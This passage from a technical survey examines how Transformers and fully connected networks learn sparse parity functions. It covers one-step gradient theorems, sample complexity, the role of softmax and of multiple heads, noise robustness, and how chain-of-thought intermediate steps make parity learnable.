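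The model is also simpler than an ordinary attention layer. A mask prevents the query from reading the bits, so the scores depend only on positions and the attention weights are the same for every input. Each head is therefore a linear function of the input, and the whole model is a fully connected layer with two linear neurons, whose $2T$ weights are computed from $2p$ trained numbers, followed by a multiplication. The comparison with fully connected networks assumes that those networks can adjust every first-layer weight separately. The theorem therefore shows that tying the weights together through position encodings saves parameters, and this saving does not depend on attention's ability to attend to different positions for different inputs.

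Multiplying the two averages also builds the right rule into the model, so it has nothing left to learn once the heads have found the bits. A standard Transformer uses a feedforward network instead of the multiplication, and that network has to be trained.

The condition on $p$ also does little to shorten the encodings at ordinary input lengths. If the logarithm is natural and the constant is one, $(\log T)^4$ is smaller than $T$ only for inputs longer than about 5,500 bits. At $T = 100$, it is about 450, so one-hot encodings would be shorter.

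In experiments, training succeeded reliably with encodings much shorter than the theorem requires. Han and Ghoshdastidar trained the model on inputs of 4 to 512 bits with encodings of 4 to 100 entries, using 40,000 examples and 50 runs for each combination. They counted the runs that reached a squared error below 0.00001 on new inputs. A clear boundary, roughly proportional to $(\log T)^4$, separated the sizes at which training failed from those at which it succeeded reliably.

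The grid is less informative about the growth rate. Between 64 and 512 bits, $(\log T)^4$ rises about fivefold while $T$ rises eightfold. Over that range, a boundary proportional to $T^{0.78}$ would look almost the same as one proportional to $(\log T)^4$, and distinguishing them would require much longer inputs.

### How many examples the gradient step needs

Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that one step succeeds on a finite data set if there are at least $p\,T^4$ examples, which is six billion for $T = 100$ and $p = 60$. They acknowledge that this is far more than the near-linear number of examples that suffices for a fully connected network trained by SGD.

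The fourth power comes from a crude step in the proof, which bounds each example's gradient by 8. Averaging over $n$ examples reduces the noise to about $8/\sqrt{n}$, which falls below the gradient's signal of size $1/T^2$ only when $n$ exceeds a constant multiple of $T^4$. But at the start of training, individual gradients are much smaller than 8, because the average of $T$ random bits is usually about $1/\sqrt{T}$ in size.

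A rough calculation gives a more plausible number. With orthogonal encodings, one example's contribution to the score of a position has a random part of about $2/T^{3/2}$, compared with a signal of $2/T^2$. The signal then stands out after about $T$ examples, times a logarithmic factor. Short encodings mix the noise from different positions, which raises the requirement to about

$$T + \frac{T^2}{p}$$

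examples, again up to a logarithm.

The statistical-query bound suggests the same tradeoff. If a network with $2p$ trained weights takes a single gradient step, the bound requires the gradient to be as accurate as an average over at least about $T^2/p$ examples, assuming worst-case errors. So if $p$ is only a power of $\log T$, a one-step learner needs nearly $T^2$ examples to make up for having so few parameters. Taking more steps relaxes the bound.

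In practice the model needed far fewer examples than the proof requires. Han and Ghoshdastidar fixed the length of the encodings at 60 and trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, with inputs of 40 to 600 bits. The number of examples needed for reliable success grew roughly in proportion to $T$. These runs took 40 gradient steps instead of one, so they don't test the one-step theorem directly. They suggest that the model needs about as many examples as a fully connected network, and give no sign that it needs fewer. Han and Ghoshdastidar call proving a better bound an open problem.

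### Softmax against linear and error-function attention

To test whether softmax matters, Han and Ghoshdastidar replaced it with linear attention and with the error function (erf), an S-shaped curve that acts on each score separately. They used inputs of 30 bits, encodings of length 20 and 50 runs of 100 epochs, each epoch being one pass through the data. The results with the step size from the theorem, about 80,000 here, were as follows:

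| Attention | Outcome at the large step size |
|---|---|
| Softmax | Almost every run converged within a few epochs, with each head on its own bit |
| Linear | The loss fluctuated around 0.5, and about half of the runs converged, much later |
| Error function | The heads did not specialise, and the loss stayed near 0.9 in most runs |

With a step size of 2, the softmax heads gradually settled on different bits. The other two versions sometimes found the relevant bits but failed to converge in more than half of the runs.

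Overlaps between encodings are a likely reason for the difference. Random vectors of length 20 typically overlap by about 0.22. If a step raises the scores of the two relevant positions by 10, it also randomly raises or lowers the scores of the other 28 by about 3 each. When the weights are linear in the scores, the irrelevant bits together add a random sum of about 17 to the head's output, which obscures a relevant bit with a weight of 10. With softmax, the weights of the relevant positions are proportional to $e^{10}$ and those of the others to values around $e^{3}$, so most of the attention goes to the relevant positions.

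The paper concludes that softmax is necessary for fast and reliable learning. About half of the linear runs eventually learned XOR, though, so softmax is not necessary for learning it. The large step size came from an analysis of softmax and may be a poor choice for the alternatives, and testing only two step sizes is not a thorough search. The smaller step size is the fairer test, and softmax also performed better there.

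### Parities of more than two bits

The proof covers only $k = 2$. The natural extension to larger parities is to multiply the averages of $k$ heads. If all of them start with uniform attention, the output is the $k$-th power of the average bit:

$$f(x) = \left( \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} x_i \right)^{k} .$$

Multiplying this out gives $T^k$ products of $k$ bits, each with coefficient $1/T^k$. A product equals the label only if it contains each of the $k$ hidden bits exactly once, and there are $k!$ orders in which this can happen. Every other product is uncorrelated with the label. Therefore

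$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] = \frac{k!}{T^k} .$$

For $T = 100$, this is $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for two bits, $6 \times 10^{-6}$ for three and $7 \times 10^{-10}$ for six. With fewer than $k$ heads, no product contains all the hidden bits, so the correlation is exactly zero whatever the attention weights. Rajaraman and colleagues also found that $k$ heads are necessary when only a threshold follows the attention layer.

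With an exact gradient, a larger step size could make up for a correlation this small, but with real data the noise matters too. The noise also shrinks as $k$ grows, because each head's gradient is multiplied by the averages of the other $k - 1$ heads, which are all close to zero. For orthogonal encodings, the same rough calculation gives a signal smaller than the noise in one example by a factor of about $T^{(k-1)/2}$, so detecting the signal takes about $T^{k-1}$ examples. This is the same power of $T$ as for sign descent on a fully connected network. A product of heads that starts from uniform attention therefore has no evident advantage in finding the hidden bits.

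Dividing the bits among the heads is also harder, because three or more queries cannot all be opposites of each other the way two can. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that a model for larger parities may need extra heads so that the starting points differ enough. A fixed product of all the heads would then no longer be the right output, so the model would have to learn its output function.

They ran preliminary trials on parities of three bits, with 50 runs per setting. A model with three heads and a fixed product learned quickly on inputs of 40 and 100 bits, even without a specially chosen initialization. They compared it with a model that had six heads and a trainable feedforward network in place of the product. On 40 bits, this second model converged in some runs at every encoding length they tried (30, 60 and 90), but on 100 bits it did so only with the longest encodings.

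The second model is closer to a real Transformer, and its difficulties suggest that much of the first model's success comes from having the right output function built in. A trainable feedforward network starts with random weights, so the heads' gradients early in training depend on a function that has little to do with parity. Paren also found that complete Transformers struggled with larger parities.

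### More heads speed up the search

One attention head followed by a feedforward network can represent a parity of any size, but standard Transformers usually have many more heads. *Two Speeds of Learning*, for example, uses 128 heads of dimension 8 for a parity of three bits among 40, a design taken from Barak and colleagues. Experiments on larger parities indicate that the extra heads help the model find the hidden bits during training.

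In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer Transformers on the parity of six bits out of 100. Accuracy plateaued and then rose sharply, and Transformers with more heads left the plateau earlier. The paper describes the heads as parallel search queries. Adding heads sped up training more than enlarging each head or widening the feedforward network did.

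More heads usually mean a larger network, so they ran two further comparisons to separate these effects. In one, the heads' combined outputs always had 256 numbers, so models with more heads had smaller heads. In the other, every head output 256 numbers and the model averaged these outputs instead of placing them side by side, so the feedforward network received a vector of the same length however many heads there were. Models with more heads still trained faster in both comparisons. In the first, the extra heads add no weights, so the speed-up cannot come from having more parameters.

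The one-step theorem suggests a possible explanation. In its setting, the heads amplify small initial differences, which takes longer when those differences are close to zero. A model with more heads has more random starting points, so it is more likely that some of them already favour useful positions. This is only an analogy, since the theorem doesn't cover two layers or trained output functions.

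A Transformer can also learn a parity without using attention to select bits. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a solution in which the attention layer spreads its weight evenly and copies all $T$ bits into one long vector, and the feedforward network then finds the hidden bits and computes their parity. Such a model would effectively be a fully connected network. To see which solution a Transformer learns in practice, they tracked how much attention reached the six hidden bits through both layers of a 16-head model. In two runs with different random seeds, this amount rose as accuracy rose. This is evidence that the Transformer uses attention to select the bits, but it doesn't establish that the attention caused the rise in accuracy.

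Panigrahi and colleagues used two layers because they found one-layer Transformers hard to train on this task. Edelman and colleagues had successfully trained a one-layer Transformer in 2021, but on three-bit parities with much shorter inputs.

In practice, many attention heads remain redundant and learn similar things. To capture this pattern, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed several softmax heads trained by SGD on a version of single-location regression, the task in which one token determines the answer. The heads first go through a phase in which none specialises, then align with the different hidden directions one after another. In the XOR model, by contrast, both heads specialise in the same step, because there are exactly two and they start as opposites.

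## What direct comparisons on parity have found

The proof for the XOR of two hidden bits applies to a model built for that task, so it doesn't establish how ordinary Transformers compare with MLPs on longer parities. Paren tested this with more than 50,000 training runs. The MLPs learned longer parities and kept improving with more data, while the Transformers were more robust to wrong labels. But these parities were not sparse, because the label depended on half of the input bits ($k = T/2$).

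### The same training budget for both networks

Both networks had three layers. At the standard size, the MLP had 320 neurons in each hidden layer and received the whole input at once. The Transformer, a small version of the GPT architecture, read one bit per token, used a vector of 320 numbers at each position and had 20 attention heads per layer. Each network trained on batches of 256 examples for up to 10,000 steps, and Paren averaged at least five runs for every setting.

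With 8,000 training examples, both networks reliably learned parities on 16 bits. With 80,000 examples, the MLP reached 22 bits, but the Transformer got worse. Its accuracy on new inputs after 10,000 steps was as follows:

| Training examples | 12 bits | 16 bits | 18 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 100% | 90% | 54% |
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| 24,000 | 100% | 99.6% | 55% |
| 80,000 | 97.5% | 74% | 50% |
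| Fresh examples at every step | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The Transformer failed for different reasons at the top and bottom of the 18-bit column. With 2,400 training examples, it classified 99 percent of them correctly, so it had memorised them without finding the rule. With 80,000, it classified only 51 percent correctly, so it had not learned even the training examples.

A shortage of information cannot explain either failure, because there are only 48,620 ways to choose nine bits from 18, and a few dozen correct labels are enough to identify the right subset. The statistical-query bound is no obstacle either, since there are only 924 ways to choose six bits from 12, far too few for the bound to rule anything out.

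### More steps for more data

Paren then let the number of steps grow with the data, at 1.25 steps per training example. On average, each example now appeared in 320 batches, whatever the size of the data set. More data helped the Transformer under this rule:

| Training examples | Steps | Longest parity learned reliably |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 3,000 | 14 bits |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 16 bits |
| 24,000 | 30,000 | 16 bits |
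| 80,000 | 100,000 | 18 bits |
| 240,000 | 300,000 | 20 bits |

The Transformer therefore did poorly under the fixed budget mostly because training stopped too early. It still needed far more training than the MLP, which learned 22-bit parities from 80,000 examples in 10,000 steps.

Paren also found signs that larger data sets slow the Transformer down even under the growing budget. On 22 bits, it reached 90 percent training accuracy with 24,000 examples but only 77 percent with 240,000 examples and ten times as many steps. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because memorising 24,000 labels is easier than memorising 240,000. On new inputs, the Transformer trained on the larger data set did better, with 70 percent accuracy compared with 60 percent.

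Small differences in these averages mean little. With 8,000 examples, the two budgets are identical, yet average accuracy on 18 bits was 76 percent in one set of runs and 71 percent in the other.

### Why repeated examples can speed up training

Other researchers had already found that repeating training examples can help. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024), Charton and Kempe trained four-layer Transformers to predict the eigenvalues of $10 \times 10$ matrices, using up to 500 million examples, counting repeats. Of the 30 models that trained on a limited data set, four reached 99 percent accuracy. Three had trained on 50 million examples ten times each, and one on 10 million examples 50 times each. Such tasks normally required Transformers with eight or twelve layers.

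Paren's 12-bit results suggest that repeating inputs does not explain why a fixed training set helps. The Transformer reached 97.5 percent accuracy with a fixed set of 80,000 examples and stayed at 50 percent with fresh examples. Only 4,096 different 12-bit inputs exist, so the run with "fresh" examples, which drew 2.56 million of them, showed the network each input about 625 times. The fixed set almost certainly contained all 4,096 inputs as well.

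The fixed set and fresh examples differ in how evenly the inputs occur. In the fixed set, one input might appear 12 times and another 28 times, and this imbalance pushes the weights in the same direction throughout training. With fresh examples, the imbalance changes from batch to batch and averages out.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, argue that such sampling biases are the main reason small data sets speed up training. They analyse a single neuron that learns the XOR of two hidden bits, $y = x_1 x_2$:

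$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, a\, (w^\top x)^2 .$$

The weights $w$ have to find the two relevant bits, but their gradient is proportional to the output weight $a$. In a wide network, $a$ starts close to zero, so $w$ hardly moves until $a$ has grown. Each step with step size $\eta$ changes $a$ by $\eta q / 2$, where

$$q = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s=1}^{N} y^{(s)} \big( w^\top x^{(s)} \big)^2$$

is an average over the $N$ training examples.

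Over all possible inputs, this average is $2 w_1 w_2$, which is of order $1/T$ for random starting weights of length one. A finite sample adds a random part of about $1.7/\sqrt{N}$. With $T = 100$ and $N = 400$, the random part is about 0.09, while the average over all inputs is typically about 0.01. The random part therefore makes the output weight $a$ grow several times faster. It contains almost no information about which bits matter, but the larger $a$ lets $w$ learn faster once training switches to the full data.

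Liu and colleagues prove that this two-stage training needs at most about $(NT)^{1/4}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, if $N$ is between $T$ and $T^2$. Their bound for training on the full data from the start is about $\sqrt{m}$ steps for a network of width $m$. Both are upper bounds, and Liu and colleagues note that their analysis of the full-data stage is probably not tight, so their experiments are stronger evidence than this comparison.

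In one experiment, an MLP was trained first on a small data set with random labels and then on the large data set with the correct ones. It learned the parity about as quickly as with correct labels in both stages, which is hard to explain unless the first stage helps by changing the size of the weights. The speed-up also remained after chance imbalances in individual input bits were removed from the small data set.

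The effect also appears in MLPs. With a parity of six bits among 20, an MLP trained on 16,384 examples converged in 1,500 steps, while one trained on all 1,048,576 possible inputs needed more than 2,000. Each step used the whole data set, so training on the smaller set took about a hundredth of the computation, and noise from random batches cannot explain the difference.

Paren's MLPs, by contrast, kept improving with more data. The optimiser may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues trained their MLPs with plain gradient descent, while Paren used Adam, whose separate step sizes keep layers with small gradients from learning much more slowly than the others.

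If small data sets help by balancing the layers, adjusting the layers directly should help too. In MLPs, Liu and colleagues closed the gap between small and large data sets by choosing suitable starting weights, and nearly closed it with a separate learning rate for each layer. In Transformers, the query and key matrices mattered most. When every batch contained new data, the best starting values for these matrices were eight times the usual size, which makes the attention scores 64 times larger. With 100 passes over a small data set, the best starting values were only twice the usual size.

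This fits how attention learns. Because the query and key matrices scale each other's gradients, small starting values keep attention nearly uniform for a long time. Normalising the queries and keys, a common practice in large models, almost closed the gap on parity but slowed learning on modular addition and on a regression task. Paren varied the learning rate and the size of the Transformer but not the starting scale of these matrices, so the Transformer's failure on fresh data may partly reflect its starting weights.

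Both papers also describe training schedules that use the effect. With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, Paren found that a Transformer did better when it trained on only a tenth of the data for the first 90 percent of training than when it switched to the full set earlier. Liu and colleagues enlarged the data set in six stages, and their Transformers trained faster on parity than when they repeated one small set.

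### Sensitivity and the preference for simple functions

Apart from the speed of training, architectures can differ in which rule they settle on when several fit the data. A useful measure here is sensitivity, the probability that flipping one random bit of a random input changes the output:

$$\mathcal{S}(f) = \Pr_{x,\,i}\big[ f(x) \ne f(x^{\oplus i}) \big] ,$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the input with bit $i$ flipped. A parity of $k$ bits has a sensitivity of $k/T$, because its label changes exactly when the flipped bit is relevant. On 40 bits, this is 0.1 for a parity of four bits and 1 for a parity of all 40. A three-way AND has a sensitivity of only 0.019. A function that assigns a random label to every input has a sensitivity of about 0.5.

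Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, found that Transformers favour functions of low sensitivity. They compared Transformers with recurrent networks, mainly LSTMs, but not with MLPs. When they drew all weights at random from a wide range, the Transformers were much more likely than the LSTMs to compute a function of very low sensitivity. With the starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, though the Transformers' was somewhat lower.

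The preference for less sensitive functions persisted after training. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs to memorise random labels for 1,000 random 40-bit strings. Many functions fit such data perfectly, and the Transformers learned much less sensitive ones than the LSTMs. On functions that depend on only a few of the input bits, the Transformers generalised almost perfectly even when 10 percent of the training labels were wrong, while the LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and did poorly on new inputs.

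This preference should help with sparse parities, which have low sensitivity, but do little for Paren's task, because a parity of half the bits has a sensitivity of 0.5, the same as a random function. Paren's experiments therefore test Transformers on a kind of parity where they lack their best-documented advantage.

### Wrong labels

Paren's Transformers lost less accuracy than the MLPs as label noise increased, but more as the parity became longer. The training labels were correct with a probability between 60 and 100 percent, and both networks trained for more steps when they had more data. Paren measured accuracy on inputs with correct labels. The MLPs did well on long parities with little noise, especially with more data, but often memorised the wrong labels when there was more noise.

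Paren attributes the Transformers' robustness to a preference for simple functions. Sensitivity alone does not clearly explain the robustness, since these parities are as sensitive as random functions. A simpler explanation is that the Transformer had protection against overfitting and the MLP had none. The Transformer trained with weight decay and with dropout, which switches off a random 10 percent of a network's internal values at each step. Giving both networks the same protection, or tuning it separately for each, would help distinguish the two explanations.

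In another experiment, each input contained five parities, on 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 bits, which predicted the label correctly for 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent of the examples, respectively. A network could do fairly well by learning one of the shorter parities without finding the longest. With 8,000 examples, a small Transformer reached about 78 percent accuracy, far above the best MLP, but the MLPs were ahead with much more data. No network came close to 100 percent accuracy.

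### Wrong inputs

When the input bits are noisy, the rule that best predicts the label from them may not be the true rule. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, studied this in Transformers and LSTMs, but again not in MLPs. They computed each label from a clean string, flipped each input bit with probability $p$, and trained the networks on the noisy strings. They then tested whether the networks could label clean strings correctly.

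For a parity, noise in the inputs amounts to noise in the labels. The parity of the noisy string equals the correct label whenever an even number of relevant bits have flipped. If each of the $k$ relevant bits flips independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $(1 + (1 - 2p)^k)/2$, the same formula as for a sum of $k$ noisy labels in Gaussian elimination. With $p = 0.1$, the probability is 70 percent for a parity of four bits and 58 percent for eight. The true parity is still the best possible prediction, so a network that minimises its error on noisy data can still find it. Peters and colleagues trained 300 LSTMs and 300 Transformers on parities of four bits among 20. With any noise, the LSTMs almost never learned the rule, but some Transformers still did.

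Most other functions behave differently. Suppose noise flips each input bit of a three-way AND with probability 0.25. If the three relevant bits all appear to be 1, the probability that they really were is $0.75^3$, or 42 percent. The best prediction is therefore 0 for every input, so a network that minimises its error on the noisy data will learn to ignore the inputs.

Noise usually makes the best predictor less sensitive than the true function. For random functions of many bits, Peters and colleagues derived that flipping a fifth of the bits lowers the best predictor's average sensitivity from 0.5 to about 0.34. They then trained Transformers on 3,200 random functions, each depending on five to seven of ten bits. The Transformers predicted the noisy data almost as well as possible but typically failed to learn the true function when it was much more sensitive than the best predictor.

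To isolate the effect of the Transformer's own bias, Peters and colleagues looked for a function where the true rule and a simpler one predict noisy data about equally well. In their example, the label is 1 when exactly three or four of eight hidden bits are ones, and the model sees these bits after each has had a 20 percent chance of being flipped. By direct calculation, the best predictor also gives the label 1 when it sees two ones, but it is right in only 52 percent of those cases. The Transformers moved towards the simpler rule, while the LSTMs memorised the training data. When the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, the Transformers could learn the true rule, but only if the strength of this term was carefully chosen.

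Their comparison is fairer than most in its choice of network sizes and settings. In the parity experiment, the median Transformer had about 32,500 parameters and the median LSTM about 46,500. The researchers drew the other settings at random, after discarding those that consistently failed on clean data. The results are good evidence that Transformers tolerate noise better than LSTMs on sparse parities, but no evidence about MLPs.

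### Parameters and arithmetic

At the standard size, Paren's Transformer had roughly 3.7 million parameters and the MLP had 110,000. Paren chose these sizes so that both networks succeeded on some parities and failed on others over a similar range of lengths. The Transformer's larger size does not easily explain why it did worse on long parities, because widening either network generally helped. The smallest MLP, with about 2,000 parameters, learned 18-bit parities from fresh examples within 10,000 steps, while the smallest Transformer, with about 40,000, struggled with 8-bit parities.

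Paren also compared the networks on the data with five parities by multiplying parameters by training steps. By this measure, the MLPs were about ten times as efficient. The actual difference in the amount of arithmetic is probably larger, because an MLP uses each weight once per input, while a Transformer uses most of its weights at every position, and these inputs had 65 positions including padding.

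Paren notes that this differs from what the XOR theorem of Han and Ghoshdastidar might suggest. The results do not conflict, since the theorem concerns two hidden bits in a growing input and counts only trained parameters. In Paren's experiments, the number of relevant bits grows with the input, so attention cannot ignore nearly all of the input.

### Sparser parities

One of Paren's side results comes closer to sparse parity. In some runs with two parities per input, one parity was pure noise, so the network had to learn a parity of four bits among 14 to 20, with 15 percent of the labels wrong. Adding irrelevant bits had a fairly small effect, which was largest when data were scarce. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the informative parity. But the Transformer had at least 100,000 training steps and the MLP only 10,000, so the result does not show equal efficiency.

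*Two Speeds of Learning* trained both architectures on a much sparser problem, the parity of three bits among 40. The purpose was to study grokking, and the two set-ups differed in almost every respect:

| | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | About 41,000 | About 6.3 million |
| Training examples | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Batch size | 50 | 512 |
| Training steps | 48,000 | About 6,000 |
| Optimiser | SGD | AdamW |
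| Loss | Hinge | Cross-entropy |

Only one of the three Transformer runs had a clear delay before generalisation, so the runs cannot show which architecture needs fewer examples or less time. The networks do seem to organise their internal representations differently. In the MLPs, the centres of the two classes became more aligned during training and their directions of spread less aligned, while in the Transformers the opposite happened. The two architectures were trained with different optimisers and losses, so this difference may not be due to architecture alone.

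### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair comparison on sparse parity would keep $k$ small and fixed while $T$ grows, and would give both networks the same training examples and the same amount of tuning. Paren repeated some of the Transformer runs with the MLP's learning rate and again found that accuracy rose and then fell with more data, but the two networks' regularisation still differed. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that the starting scale of each layer also needs tuning, since a poor choice can be mistaken for a disadvantage of the architecture or of a large data set.

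Size is harder to equalise, and Paren argues that no single way of matching the networks is clearly fair, because they differ in parameters, arithmetic, memory use and running time. On a 16-bit parity at the standard sizes, the Transformer performs roughly 600 times as many multiplications per example as the MLP. If both train for 10,000 steps, the Transformer therefore does far more computation, and the MLP would need about six million steps to match it.

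Researchers could train several sizes of each network, rather than one, and compare the best results at each budget, separately for examples, parameters and arithmetic. They could also count how many random starts succeed, because an average accuracy of 75 percent can mean that half of the runs learned the parity perfectly and the other half learned nothing. If the number of examples needed at equal arithmetic grew more slowly with $T$ for the Transformer than for the MLP, that would be direct evidence of an advantage on sparse parity. Experiments have found such a difference when the relevant token is identified in each input, but none of these parity experiments measures it.

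## How intermediate steps lower the cost of parity

The networks in the previous section's parity experiments trained only on final labels. Learning becomes much easier if each training example also contains partial results, such as the parity of two of the hidden bits. Language models produce similar partial results when they write a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before an answer. Researchers have proved that with such steps, the amount of training needed no longer grows exponentially with $k$. Most of the proofs concern Transformers, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to attention.

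### A tree of two-bit products

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, split a parity into products of two values at a time. Suppose $T = 16$ and the eight hidden bits, written as $+1$ or $-1$, have the values in the first row below. Each later row multiplies neighbouring pairs from the row above it:

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
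| Hidden bits | +1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, +1 |
| 1 | −1, +1, +1, −1 |
| 2 | −1, −1 |
| 3 | +1 |

If $k$ is a power of two, the parity of $k$ bits can be computed with $k - 1$ pairwise products on $\log_2 k$ levels. For $k = 8$, the training data list the seven products after the 16 input bits, as positions 17 to 23, and the last product is the label. The learner has to find out which two earlier positions are multiplied to give each product. For example, position 17 might always hold the product of positions 1 and 4.

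Intermediate steps replace one large search with several small ones. With $T = 64$ and $k = 32$, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible subsets to search. Computing the parity as a tree of pairwise products requires 31 searches instead, each over at most 4,371 pairs of earlier positions.

### Training a Transformer to write the products

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analysed a one-layer Transformer that generates the products one at a time, taking its earlier outputs as input. A single attention head averages earlier values, and a fixed function $\phi$, with $\phi(0) = -1$ and $\phi(\pm 1) = 1$, replaces the feedforward network. If the head puts half of its weight on each of two values, their average is 0 when they differ and $\pm 1$ when they agree, so $\phi$ returns their product.

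At the start, the head spreads its attention evenly over the $N$ earlier positions, and their average $z$ is close to zero. There,

$$\phi(z) \approx -1 + c z^2$$

for some constant $c$, and $z^2$ contains the correct product with coefficient $2/N^2$. To leading order, a gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore raises the scores of the two correct positions by $2c\eta/N^2$ and leaves the others unchanged. Since $N$ is at least $T$ and less than $2T$, the signal is of order $1/T^2$, as in the two-head XOR model.

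A network that trains only on the final label gets a far weaker signal. Kim and Suzuki cite a 2017 theorem by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah, which limits the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden subset. If $F$ bounds the size of the network's own gradients, the mean square of this part over all parities is at most

$$\frac{F^2}{\binom{T}{k}} .$$

When half of the bits are relevant, its typical size shrinks roughly like $2^{-k}$. For $T = 64$ and $k = 32$, it is about a billionth of $F$, while the signal for one product is a constant times 0.0005. At $T = 16$ and $k = 8$ the two are similar in size, so the advantage shows only on larger problems.

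Kim and Suzuki proved that one gradient step is enough to learn the whole tree if the training input contains the correct earlier products, a method called teacher forcing. The step size and the number of examples must both be slightly larger than $T^2$. The number of examples must be this large because chance correlations in $n$ examples are about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the proof requires these to stay below $1/T$. The proof also assumes one-hot positional encodings and attention scores that depend only on position.

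Their lower bound for training without the products applies when $k$ grows in proportion to $T$. With exponentially many examples, any method that makes a polynomial number of gradient queries does hardly better than always answering zero, if an adversary can add tiny errors to the gradients. With fewer examples, the proven gap between training with and without the products is small. If the gradient errors can be as large as the positive result allows, the bound requires more than about $T^{\epsilon/4}$ queries once there are $T^{11+\epsilon}$ examples. For $T = 64$ and $\epsilon = 1$, that is about three gradient steps on $5 \times 10^{21}$ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

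Without teacher forcing, the model trains on its own earlier outputs, although the loss still compares every product with its correct value. Errors on one level then cause errors on the levels above. Kim and Suzuki proved that $\log_2 k$ updates are enough in this case, or five for $k = 32$, because the model learns one more level with each update. Their proof relies on a mask that restricts which values each level can use, a filter that blanks outputs based on untrained levels, and attention scores rounded to whole numbers.

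The experiments tested four versions of the model with 100,000 examples of 64 bits each. With $k = 32$, the version that trained on the final label alone learned nothing, and extra layers didn't help. The version with teacher forcing and the version with the filter both solved the task. The version that trained on its own outputs without the filter improved on the early products but never predicted the final label better than chance.

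Larger Transformers show a similar difference. Wies and colleagues trained a model the size of BERT-base on parities of half the input bits. On 32-bit inputs, the model learned easily with the intermediate products, but without them it did not learn in more than two million training steps.

### How the number of examples changes

A chain can also add one hidden bit at a time. For the eight bits above, the running parities are +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, −1, +1 and +1. Given the previous running parity, a single hidden bit determines the next one. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proved that a one-layer Transformer can learn such chains from about $T$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, in a constant number of SGD steps. In the paper's model, different neurons respond to each combination of step and previous parity, so each group's target is correlated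 with one input bit. The feedforward weights learn this correlation first, then the attention concentrates on the right bit, and finally the feedforward network learns the output.

Wen and colleagues proved that without the steps, the number of examples must grow exponentially in $k$, as $2^{\Omega(k)}$. Their bound assumes that training makes a constant number of passes over the data and uses much less than $Tk$ bits of memory. It therefore doesn't depend on noise in the gradients, but it doesn't apply to networks with more memory. The theorem for training with the running parities instead requires $k$ to lie between $T/\log^5(T/\delta)$ and $T/\log^4(T/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the probability of failure. With natural logarithms, the input must have tens of thousands of bits before $k$ can be even 2.

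In experiments at more ordinary sizes, Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer Transformer on 30-bit inputs and counted the examples it processed before it classified a validation set perfectly. This count grew exponentially with $k$ when the running parities were left out, but linearly when they were included.

### Rewards and partly revealed solutions

In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own outputs and learns from a reward for them instead of from correct outputs. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on trees that compute parity, AND and OR. If each step has its own reward, the model learns the whole tree in one update. Supervised training without teacher forcing takes one update per level, or three for $k = 8$, and doesn't require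 the filter that Kim and Suzuki used.

The difference between reinforcement learning and supervised training comes from how they score a step. The reward depends on whether a step follows correctly from the model's earlier output, so multiplying two wrong values correctly still counts as a success. Supervised training compares the step with the correct value for that input, which is unrelated to the model's earlier output until the lower levels are right. Teacher forcing removes the difference because every step then starts from correct values. A reward for the final answer alone contains almost no information about a parity's hidden bits, so reinforcement learning by itself does not avoid the hardness.

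In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) make a final reward useful by showing the model the start of a worked solution. Their method, AdaBack, adjusts how much it reveals separately for each example, showing less when the model succeeds and more when it fails.

One test uses a chain of parities with 16 input bits $X_i$. For each input bit, the model writes a bit $Y_i$ of its choice, then the parity of $X_i$, $Y_i$ and the previous parity. A random answer in the right format is correct once in 65,536 attempts. If the prompt reveals everything except the last pair, a random attempt succeeds half of the time. By trying both values of $Y_i$, the model can also learn that the correct parity depends on it, which leaves only two other bits in the parity to identify.

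With 1,024 training examples, a language model with about a billion parameters learned the task in under 700 iterations of AdaBack. Ordinary reinforcement learning after supervised training never earned more than the small reward for correct formatting. An earlier method with a fixed schedule of partial solutions reached a reward of 0.8 out of 1 after more than 16,000 iterations. AdaBack still needs complete worked solutions in the training data, even though the model eventually works without them.

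### Taking the written steps away

Writing out $k - 1$ steps slows every answer. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber removed the steps gradually during training until the model answered directly. Two papers from 2026 prove that a similar procedure works for parity.

In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) remove one level of the tree at a time from the training data. Their Transformer has $\log_2 k$ layers, and each layer learns to compute one level. Every stage uses slightly more than $T^2$ fresh examples and one gradient step. After the last stage, the model computes the parity in a single pass. In an experiment with $T = 30$ and $k = 16$, the loss jumped whenever a level was removed and then quickly fell again. After four stages the model reached 100 percent accuracy, and each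 layer attended to the correct pairs.

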